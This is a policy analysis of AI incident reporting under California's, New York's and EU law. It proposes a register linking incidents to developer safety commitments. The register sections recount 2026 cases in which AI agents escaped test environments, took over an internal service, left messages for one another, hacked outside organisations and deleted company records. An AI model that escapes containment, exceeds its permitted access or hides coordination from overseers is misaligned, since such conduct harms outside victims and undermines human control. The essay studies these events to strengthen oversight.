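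In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's position was that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom's office has referred to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms (*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, Random Lengths News, 2026). If officials judged the other incidents the same way, the state's database would contain none of them, even though such a database could reveal this kind of repeated failure.

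Another problem is that the law's thresholds for a catastrophic risk apply to "a single incident". The thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose one developer's agents carry out 40 cyberattacks through the same flaw, and each does $30 million of damage. The total is $1.2 billion, but each attack is far below the threshold. The developer's duty to report them could depend on whether they count as one incident or 40, and the law has no rule for deciding.

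A large developer that departs from its published safety framework does not have to report the departure unless one of the four kinds of critical safety incident follows. If a developer skipped ten tests before an accident, Cal OES could therefore receive a report about the accident and nothing about the skipped tests.

### What Cal OES receives and what it publishes

A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law does not require the developer to identify the cause, the safeguard that failed or any earlier incident of the same kind. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to. In European aviation, by contrast, an organisation that identifies a risk must submit the final results of its analysis.

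Suppose a developer files two reports a year apart, both about models that disabled their own monitoring. Engineers had skipped the same promised test each time, but the developer mentions this only in the first report. Officials would see two similar events at one company without learning that they had a common cause.

The public will see much less. The reports are exempt from California's public records law because the legislature found they could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, but it must be anonymised and aggregated. If the first summary mentions four incidents, readers may not be able to tell whether four developers had one each or one developer had all four. As of August 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration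 Center* web page linked to the confidential reporting portal but gave no figures or published reports.

Cal OES knows who filed each report, so it could look for patterns itself. The law requires it to review developers' reports but not to compare them with earlier ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how California sorts incident information among the early choices that will shape its management of AI risk for years. Setting up a way to compare reports would be easier before many have accumulated.

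Employee reports under SB 53 may reveal more about broken commitments than incident reports do. The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe their employer has violated it. For a large developer, violations include not following its own framework. Several such reports about one company could expose a systemic lapse even if nobody had been hurt. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish information about these reports, but only in anonymised, aggregated form.

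The other record consists of documents that large developers must make public. When a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It must also publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and justify it. Outsiders can compare these documents from one release to the next and notice if the same assessment is repeatedly missing. But the developer writes the documents itself and can redact them to protect trade secrets or security.

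### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's law and requires the same four pieces of information. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, which are also confidential. The office's first anonymised summary is due in 2028, a year after California's.

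The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's SB 53 in several ways that matter for finding patterns. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days start when the incident is discovered, so a company there might delay concluding that one has occurred to gain time.

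New York also sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations by large developers, up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum stays at $1 million. The later violation does not have to resemble the first, so a late report followed by a misleading statement could bring the higher penalty. This is much broader than the "repeat" category in US workplace safety. But the state can impose the higher penalty only if it finds out about the violations, and developers do not have to report most of them.

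California and New York can both let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's own. New York requires developers that do so to send the state a copy of each report. California does not, so if it accepts a federal standard, it could stop receiving reports from developers that switch. A drop in the number of incidents reported to California would then not be evidence of better safety.

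New York's office can consider requiring more information by regulation, including information gathered after an incident. It could use this power to ask for causes and previous similar events without a new law.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues explain that an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

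The fundamental rights category also covers breaches that cause no physical harm. If an AI system for screening job applicants keeps unlawfully rejecting women, the infringement is reportable, even though each rejection may look minor and be hard to prove. The category does not cover a developer's voluntary promises, and the definition excludes near misses.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
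| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Are near misses included? | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | No |
| Must the report address the cause? | No | No | Yes, with the root cause left to the final report |

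Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. It may therefore be some time before European authorities have enough Article 73 reports to study.

The European Commission has published a draft reporting template for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category aimed at the most capable models. The Commission asks for little about causes at first. Sidhu and colleagues quote two of the questions, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" The company gives a definitive root cause only in its final report. This is sensible, because a company that has to name a cause within two days will often guess. But open questions can produce vague answers, and if no proper investigation follows,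 the first guess may be the only cause on file.

The Commission also asks for details that identify the product, such as its number in an EU database and its software version. An authority could use these to connect reports about the same release. The Commission asks when an incident ended but does not define the end, which could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If companies interpret this differently, one may report a single long incident where another would report several short ones.

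The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues cite it when discussing the records an investigator needs, such as logs of what users and AI agents did. These logs could show that a known cause had recurred even if the company's written report did not mention it. They also raise privacy concerns, since researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

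### The public databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents but have no legal power to demand them. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The OECD's monitor scans reputable news media for reports of harm. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also accepts public submissions and covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts incidents by cause and harm.

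Under these rules, the collections contain different events. If a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose and a nurse notices in time, the event could go into the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC. It would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, although the OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", in its monitor's name. A regulator that added up the collections' totals would count some events several times and miss others.

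Relying on the press also distorts comparisons between companies. Suppose a famous developer has ten similar failures in a year and journalists report half of them, while an obscure developer has 40 and journalists report one in 20. A database built from press reports would contain five incidents for the famous developer and only two for the obscure one, even though the obscure one had four times as many failures.

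The press favours new kinds of event, so a recurring failure can enter a database as a single incident. After a scandal, journalists may look for similar cases, and the number of recorded incidents can rise even if the systems are no worse than before. The AI Incident Database also ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage them to submit more reports. This improves coverage, but an increase in recorded incidents may then come from a few enthusiastic contributors.

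Collections based on press reports are weakest at capturing failures inside a company. Journalists rarely learn that staff skipped a test or ignored an alert unless an employee tells them or the company admits it. Even developers do not detect every incident with their own software. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some of those would probably have gone unnoticed without a complaint, which is a good reason for laws to let the public report incidents too.

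### Linking reports about the same lapse

To find a recurring lapse, an analyst has to link reports by company, model and cause, and ideally by the promise the company broke. The table shows how far each collection allows this.

| | Developer | Model | Cause | Broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE reports | Known to officials | Only if the description gives it | Only if the developer volunteers it | Not required |
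| EU serious incident reports | Known to authorities | Product and version | Likely cause first, root cause later | Only breaches of law on fundamental rights |
| Press-based databases | If the press names it | If the press names it | If the press finds it out | Rarely, and not as a standard category |

The EU's reports look the most promising for finding a shared cause, because companies must eventually identify what caused their incident. Officials, at least, can follow one developer more easily through the American reports, but these contain little that would distinguish a common cause from a coincidence. Anyone can search the press-based databases freely, but they have the least information about why an incident happened.

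Official records from different places will also be hard to combine. A single attack by an AI agent could lead to reports in California, New York and several EU countries, under two different definitions. European aviation solved a similar problem with compatible databases and a single file number for each event. California and New York could do the same fairly easily, because they use the same definition and both laws allow the agencies to share reports with other authorities, though neither requires it.

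Templates from other organisations cover more. The OECD's includes whether the AI system was the direct cause or a contributing factor, whether people relied on it too much, misused it or made a mistake, and whether several systems were involved. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, proposes a field for how often the harm occurs, which comes closest to recording whether the incident is a repeat. None of the fields that Sidhu and colleagues compare records a broken voluntary commitment.

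Databases can also undercount repeated failures. The OECD's definition allows "a series of events" to be one incident, so forty failures over a year could become one entry. Keeping a separate dated record for each occurrence, with a label connecting related ones, would preserve both the number of incidents and the number of occurrences. Sidhu and colleagues raise a harder case, in which one model causes small harms to many people or in many products. If a chatbot gives 5,000 users the same bad advice, there are 5,000 harms but perhaps only one error by the developer. An analyst should count errors to measure how often the developer failed, and affected users to measure how much damage resulted.

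### How much developers should have to report

CSET's researchers propose a hybrid system with much wider reporting, in which companies would have to report near misses and all incidents, whatever their severity, and members of the public could report voluntarily. Their case is strong when the aim is to detect systemic lapses, because some harms look insignificant individually and become serious only in aggregate. Waymo's school bus violations, for example, injured nobody but revealed a fault that could have killed a child.

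Wider reporting would also bring AI closer to the practice of other dangerous industries, which routinely monitor near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, assessed the public arrangements of 24 countries as of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

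One objection to collecting more reports is that they create more work for companies and authorities, especially if officials have to read each one. The US road safety regulator and European aviation authorities struggled to analyse the reports they already received. AI companies' automated monitors already produce so many alerts that staff struggle to check them.

The burden of reporting near misses would depend on what counts as one. A popular chatbot may produce thousands of bad answers a day, and a duty to report each one would make the serious cases hard to find. Escapes from test environments would produce far fewer reports, since Newsom's office counted only dozens of them and few companies train models large enough to fall under SB 53. A short list of reportable near misses, such as escapes and the discovery that a safeguard was switched off, would give officials cases to compare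 without overwhelming them. Developers could report less serious events in batches, provided that each event kept its own date, model and cause. Summaries without those details would hide repeated incidents, as the summary reports on medical devices did.

California has started to move towards a lower threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI called on the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees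 (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). None of this is law yet, and legislators can propose bills from 7 December.

Requiring reports of loss-of-control incidents would do more to expose repeated failures than shortening the deadline to 48 hours. Early reports help officials contain an ongoing attack, but the developer may not know the cause yet. Unless the state also requires a later report on the cause, as the EU does, it will learn about each incident sooner but may not learn that the same weakness caused the previous one.

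## How a register linking AI incidents to commitments would work

Each entry in a register would link a dated AI incident to the exact developer promise it may have broken, or state that no promise covered it. Without these links, an analyst with a database of incidents and a list of promises still cannot tell which incidents broke which promises. No regulator, company or research group is known to keep such a register, so its design has to draw on the experience of older industries and on published proposals for parts of it.

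METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has made the closest proposal. It wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outside researchers leading or reviewing the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's researchers score each case for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how far it tried to avoid detection, but not for whether the developer broke a commitment.

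Two other proposals concern the records behind each entry. Ezell and colleagues separate what an incident report should contain from what a developer should keep and give to investigators on request. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template and want companies to preserve both technical and organisational records, with the latter including who approved a decision and how staff escalated concerns. The organisational records are most likely to show why staff skipped a promised test.

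### What each entry would contain

The register needs two linked lists, one of promises and one of events. The list of promises records the exact wording of each promise, the dates each version was in force, and every occasion when it applied, including those when the developer kept it. The table shows an event entry for an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer, and who ran the system | OpenAI, running its own model |
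| Model | An unidentified internal research model |
| What happened | An agent left its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot |
| Date of event | 20 September |
| Date of detection | The same day, within minutes |
| Date of disclosure | By 25 September |
| Cause | Underlying cause not established |
| Commitment and version | Plan of 26 August 2026: after the most severe alerts, staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
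| Match | Possible |
| Developer's reply | OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety |
| Correction | A pause in training and other work with its most capable models |
| Check of the correction | Still needed |

The account of the event comes from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that the training run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the behaviour, until human reviewers stepped in. A September report by the Press Trust of India is the source for the disclosure date and the pause.

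Two hours is longer than the 30 minutes in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the 30 minutes apply only to the most severe alerts and start when OpenAI's system pages staff. The register's keeper would therefore need to ask how severe the alert was and when the system paged them. The state also complains that the run did not stop automatically. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had described automatic shutdown only as a goal.

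The cause field should allow several causes and keep superseded ones, so that readers can see how much an account has changed. In July Anthropic described three incidents involving its Claude models as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it revised this, blaming biased reasoning and recklessness in the models as well as the faulty test environment. Its September summary also mentioned that one model had deleted records at a real company, a deletion the July post had not mentioned.

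### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's best-known case began well before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that by 26 May, agents in its training runs had gained unauthorized internet access, and that an internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July.

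OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible and announced this the next day. The leaders who handled the July outage had not realised that agents were leaving messages for one another, although another team had seen this in May.

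On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was foreseeable and that the company failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. It mentions Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others. No court has tested the allegations, and losing control of an agent does not always lead to a successful attack.

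Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reported three cases among 141,006 test runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed.
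- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

The earliest of these events dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case while gathering records for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic disclosed this case on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. All four cases happened in exercises built by the same contractor, Irregular. The agents were supposed to be offline, but a faulty configuration left them connected to the internet.

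Meta's case is less well documented. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that Meta's agents also escaped a test environment and reached a real organisation in July or August. The register's keeper should mark the cause and exact dates as unknown until Meta or whoever ran the test confirms them.

A case involving Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows why the register needs to record who ran the system. In October, Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems in a mathematics benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began looking for confidential information on Epoch AI's live website, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. The researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site,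 but some agents got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

### What the cases show together

Existing databases can hide the connections between these cases. One AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers all three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July. Someone counting entries would record one incident, although there were three affected organisations and six runs. The next table compares the better-documented cases.

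| | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Anthropic, four cases | Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in the test set-up | A shared internal service gave agents a route to the internet | Internet access left on by mistake | A live website within the agents' reach |
| Tasks the agents could not solve as intended | 93% of the tasks they discussed were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved | In at least two cases, the agent had trouble reaching its fictional target | The task was deliberately impossible |
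| Who built or ran the test | OpenAI ran it | Irregular built all four exercises | Trajectory Labs ran it |
| Time from event to public disclosure | 10 days for the attack, three months for the first unintended internet access | Seven to eight months for the January case, three to four for the earliest of the others | At most 27 days |

The tasks are the most useful connection between the incidents, because several developers could adopt the same remedy. An agent that cannot solve its task within the rules may look for a solution outside them. Testers can check beforehand that a task is solvable and give the agent a permitted way to stop. By the end of August, Anthropic had asked its outside testers to confirm that tasks were solvable, and OpenAI was training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely. The Gemini agents still received an impossible task on a live network in October.

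The shared contractor, Irregular, is also worth investigating, although its involvement does not prove it was at fault. Irregular may have run more of Anthropic's riskiest tests than other contractors, and Anthropic attributed the faulty connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has also described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. A keeper should ask Irregular which developers used the same set-up and how many tests it ran for each.

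Recording the dates of each event, its detection and its disclosure shows where the delay occurred. Anthropic found its first three cases on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The long delay was in detection. If a register had only the event and disclosure dates, readers might think that Anthropic had concealed the incidents for months.

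### Which cases match a promise

A serious incident does not always mean that a developer broke a promise. The developers were running safety tests, as many of them had promised, and few had made detailed promises about how to contain the agents.

| Case | Relevant promise | Match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale internally | Possible |
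| OpenAI, 20 September | The 30-minute rule of 26 August | Possible |
| OpenAI, Australian government websites | Not enough public detail to say | Unresolved |
| Anthropic, four cases | No specific earlier promise identified | None |
| Meta | Not enough public detail to say | Unresolved |
| Gemini agents | No specific promise by Google about tests that other companies run | None |

The Hugging Face case depends on the same passage in OpenAI's framework as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The register's keeper would have to establish which version applied in July, whether OpenAI had classed the models as High, and whether a large test counts as internal deployment. If the test doesn't count, the case shows a gap in the framework rather than a breach of it.

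If the January case happened again at Anthropic, the register could now link it to a commitment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic set out practices for outside testers and said it was following them itself. Under these practices, testers should keep agents offline by default, verify the configuration before each evaluation and monitor the agents in real time. The register should not apply these practices to earlier events.

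Some smaller promises are easier to check. On 30 July Anthropic said it would publish a lightly redacted record of the Mythos 5 incident within a week. It announced the record's release in its September assessment. The register's keeper would need to find out whether a version had appeared by 6 August. Missing such a deadline would be a minor breach, but a series of missed deadlines could reveal a systemic lapse.

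### Escalation rules for a handful of developers

The register could compare each developer with its own past and use fixed triggers, because looking for outlying counts among so few developers makes little sense. The numbers in these proposed rules are judgements, not statistical thresholds.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An agent reaches an outside organisation without permission, or a developer appears to miss a specific promise | The developer answers a standard list of questions within 14 days |
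| Three similar events at one developer within 12 months | Outside reviewers look for a common cause |
| Similar events at two developers that share a contractor, a tool or a type of test | One review covers both developers |
| A similar event after a developer has reported a correction | Reviewers examine why the correction failed, whatever the total |

Events count as similar if the same kind of protection failed, even if the harm differed. Cases of agents crossing the boundary of a test would form one group, and cases of developers missing reporting deadlines would form another. Once a review starts, it would also cover new events of the same kind. Otherwise, 80 losses of control could trigger more than 20 separate reviews.

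At OpenAI, the activity that staff noticed in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July would have triggered a common-cause review six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. This is only a rough illustration, because the rule was chosen with hindsight. Staff would also have had to report each event they noticed, and the register would have had to include near misses, because none of the three events had harmed an outside organisation.

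The definition of a near miss has to be narrow, because a threshold of three would be useless if every alert counted. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September. The register could count only the incidents on a reporting law's short list, such as escapes and missing safeguards, and leave failed attempts in the developer's own logs.

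To compare a developer's incident rate with its own past rate, the keeper would need the number of test runs. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or 4.3 per 100,000. The keeper would also need to consider how thorough each search was. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, so a better search could raise the rate even if the agents behaved no worse. The fixed triggers would still apply to a developer whose record had always been bad, which these comparisons could miss.

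### The argument for tracking

The case for the register depends on three premises: incidents are relevant to whether organisations have kept their commitments, repeated incidents suggest organisational causes, and tracking them changes how organisations behave. If only the first two are true, investigators could still use the register to decide where to look, but there would be little reason to expect it to improve safety by itself.

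The 2026 cases only partly support the premise that incidents bear on promises. Two of OpenAI's cases may match a promise, but Anthropic's four do not appear to. Cases without a match are still worth recording, because they show which promises are missing. If a developer has had four incidents in outside tests and still makes no promise about such tests, there would be an obvious reason to ask why.

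The evidence that the repeated events had organisational causes is better. OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company attributed the breach to a systemic failure of alignment and security. Anthropic said its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training tasks.

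Another explanation is that the models themselves tend to behave this way. Mitchell, an expert quoted in Scientific American, stresses the human decisions behind the incidents, since the testers had asked the systems to hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, sees a further problem in the routes the agents repeatedly chose. Both can be right, because a developer chooses both how to train a model and how to test it.

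Organisational lapses and harmful model behaviour need different remedies. In a simulation of one of the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Disconnecting these models from the internet would contain them but not change their behaviour. A reviewer who finds one organisational cause should therefore also check for other causes, including the model's behaviour.

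The premise that companies behave differently when they are tracked has the weakest support. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, so publicity about one company can prompt another to act. But the attack on Hugging Face was exceptional, and a routine register entry would attract much less attention. OpenAI had also announced stronger controls less than a month before the 20 September incident.

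A register would probably work better if a regulator could demand corrections and check that they were made. In other industries, joining a voluntary programme did not reduce chemical companies' pollution, and some nuclear plants declined even after inspectors had identified the warning signs. Small fines may not be enough. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, so even 80 proven violations by both would cost them only $400,000 in total. The court order it wants, which would require OpenAI to change its practices, could matter more.

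### Objections

A register could make candid developers look worst. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records after finding the fourth case, while a developer that never searched would have nothing to report. The register should therefore show how many runs each developer searched and who found each event, and should not rank developers by their totals. In a related complaint about California's lawsuit, OpenAI argues that all major developers face these risks and that the suit singles out one company, according to Inc. Russia. Putting the same questions to every developer in the register would partly answer that complaint.

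Developers also need to be able to correct their accounts without an automatic penalty. Dubach argues that OpenAI's changes to its account were not evidence of failed reporting, but that making them silently would have been a failure. OpenAI (2026) put dated updates at the top of its first announcement about Hugging Face. Every entry in the register could have dated updates at the top too, so that readers could tell an honest correction from an unexplained change.

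Small numbers of incidents are harder to deal with. Fixed triggers avoid unreliable comparisons between companies, but three incidents may still have nothing in common. Outside testers can get larger numbers by repeating a test. Cross reports that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs in a study by the UK AI Security Institute. That is about 8%, but allowing only for chance, the underlying rate could be roughly 5% to 14%. Instead of waiting for real incidents, the institute could run the same test on each new model to see whether a developer was improving.

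The register lists dated versions of each promise, which largely solves the problem of developers rewriting them. If a developer weakens a promise soon after an event, the register should link the change to the event. The link would let readers ask for an explanation, though it would not prove bad faith, since the developer may have learned that the promise was impractical.

Some information has to remain confidential. A full account of an attack could help someone repeat it, and activity logs may contain trade secrets or data about the victims. Anthropic has withheld most of its records for now to protect the affected organisations. A register could use the two sets of records proposed by Ezell and colleagues. The public entry would record what happened, when, and which promise it concerned, while approved investigators could see the logs. Someone independent should confirm that each redaction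 is necessary, because a developer could otherwise use confidentiality to hide a breach.

The keeper's access to information is a bigger problem. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May, in June and on 5 July, which are the best evidence of a systemic lapse. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme to let METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations study its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material.

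Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. This is a good arrangement for an investigation, but a register needs permanent access. A keeper that has to renew its access with the companies it monitors may hesitate to criticise them.

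A public authority would be in a stronger position. If California's figures are correct, its investigators learned of about three times as many losses of control as OpenAI had made public. A regulator could keep the register and require developers to supply records, and independent researchers could carry out the common-cause reviews. To protect the reviewers' independence, the regulator should choose them and decide what they examine, even if developers fund the reviews through a levy.
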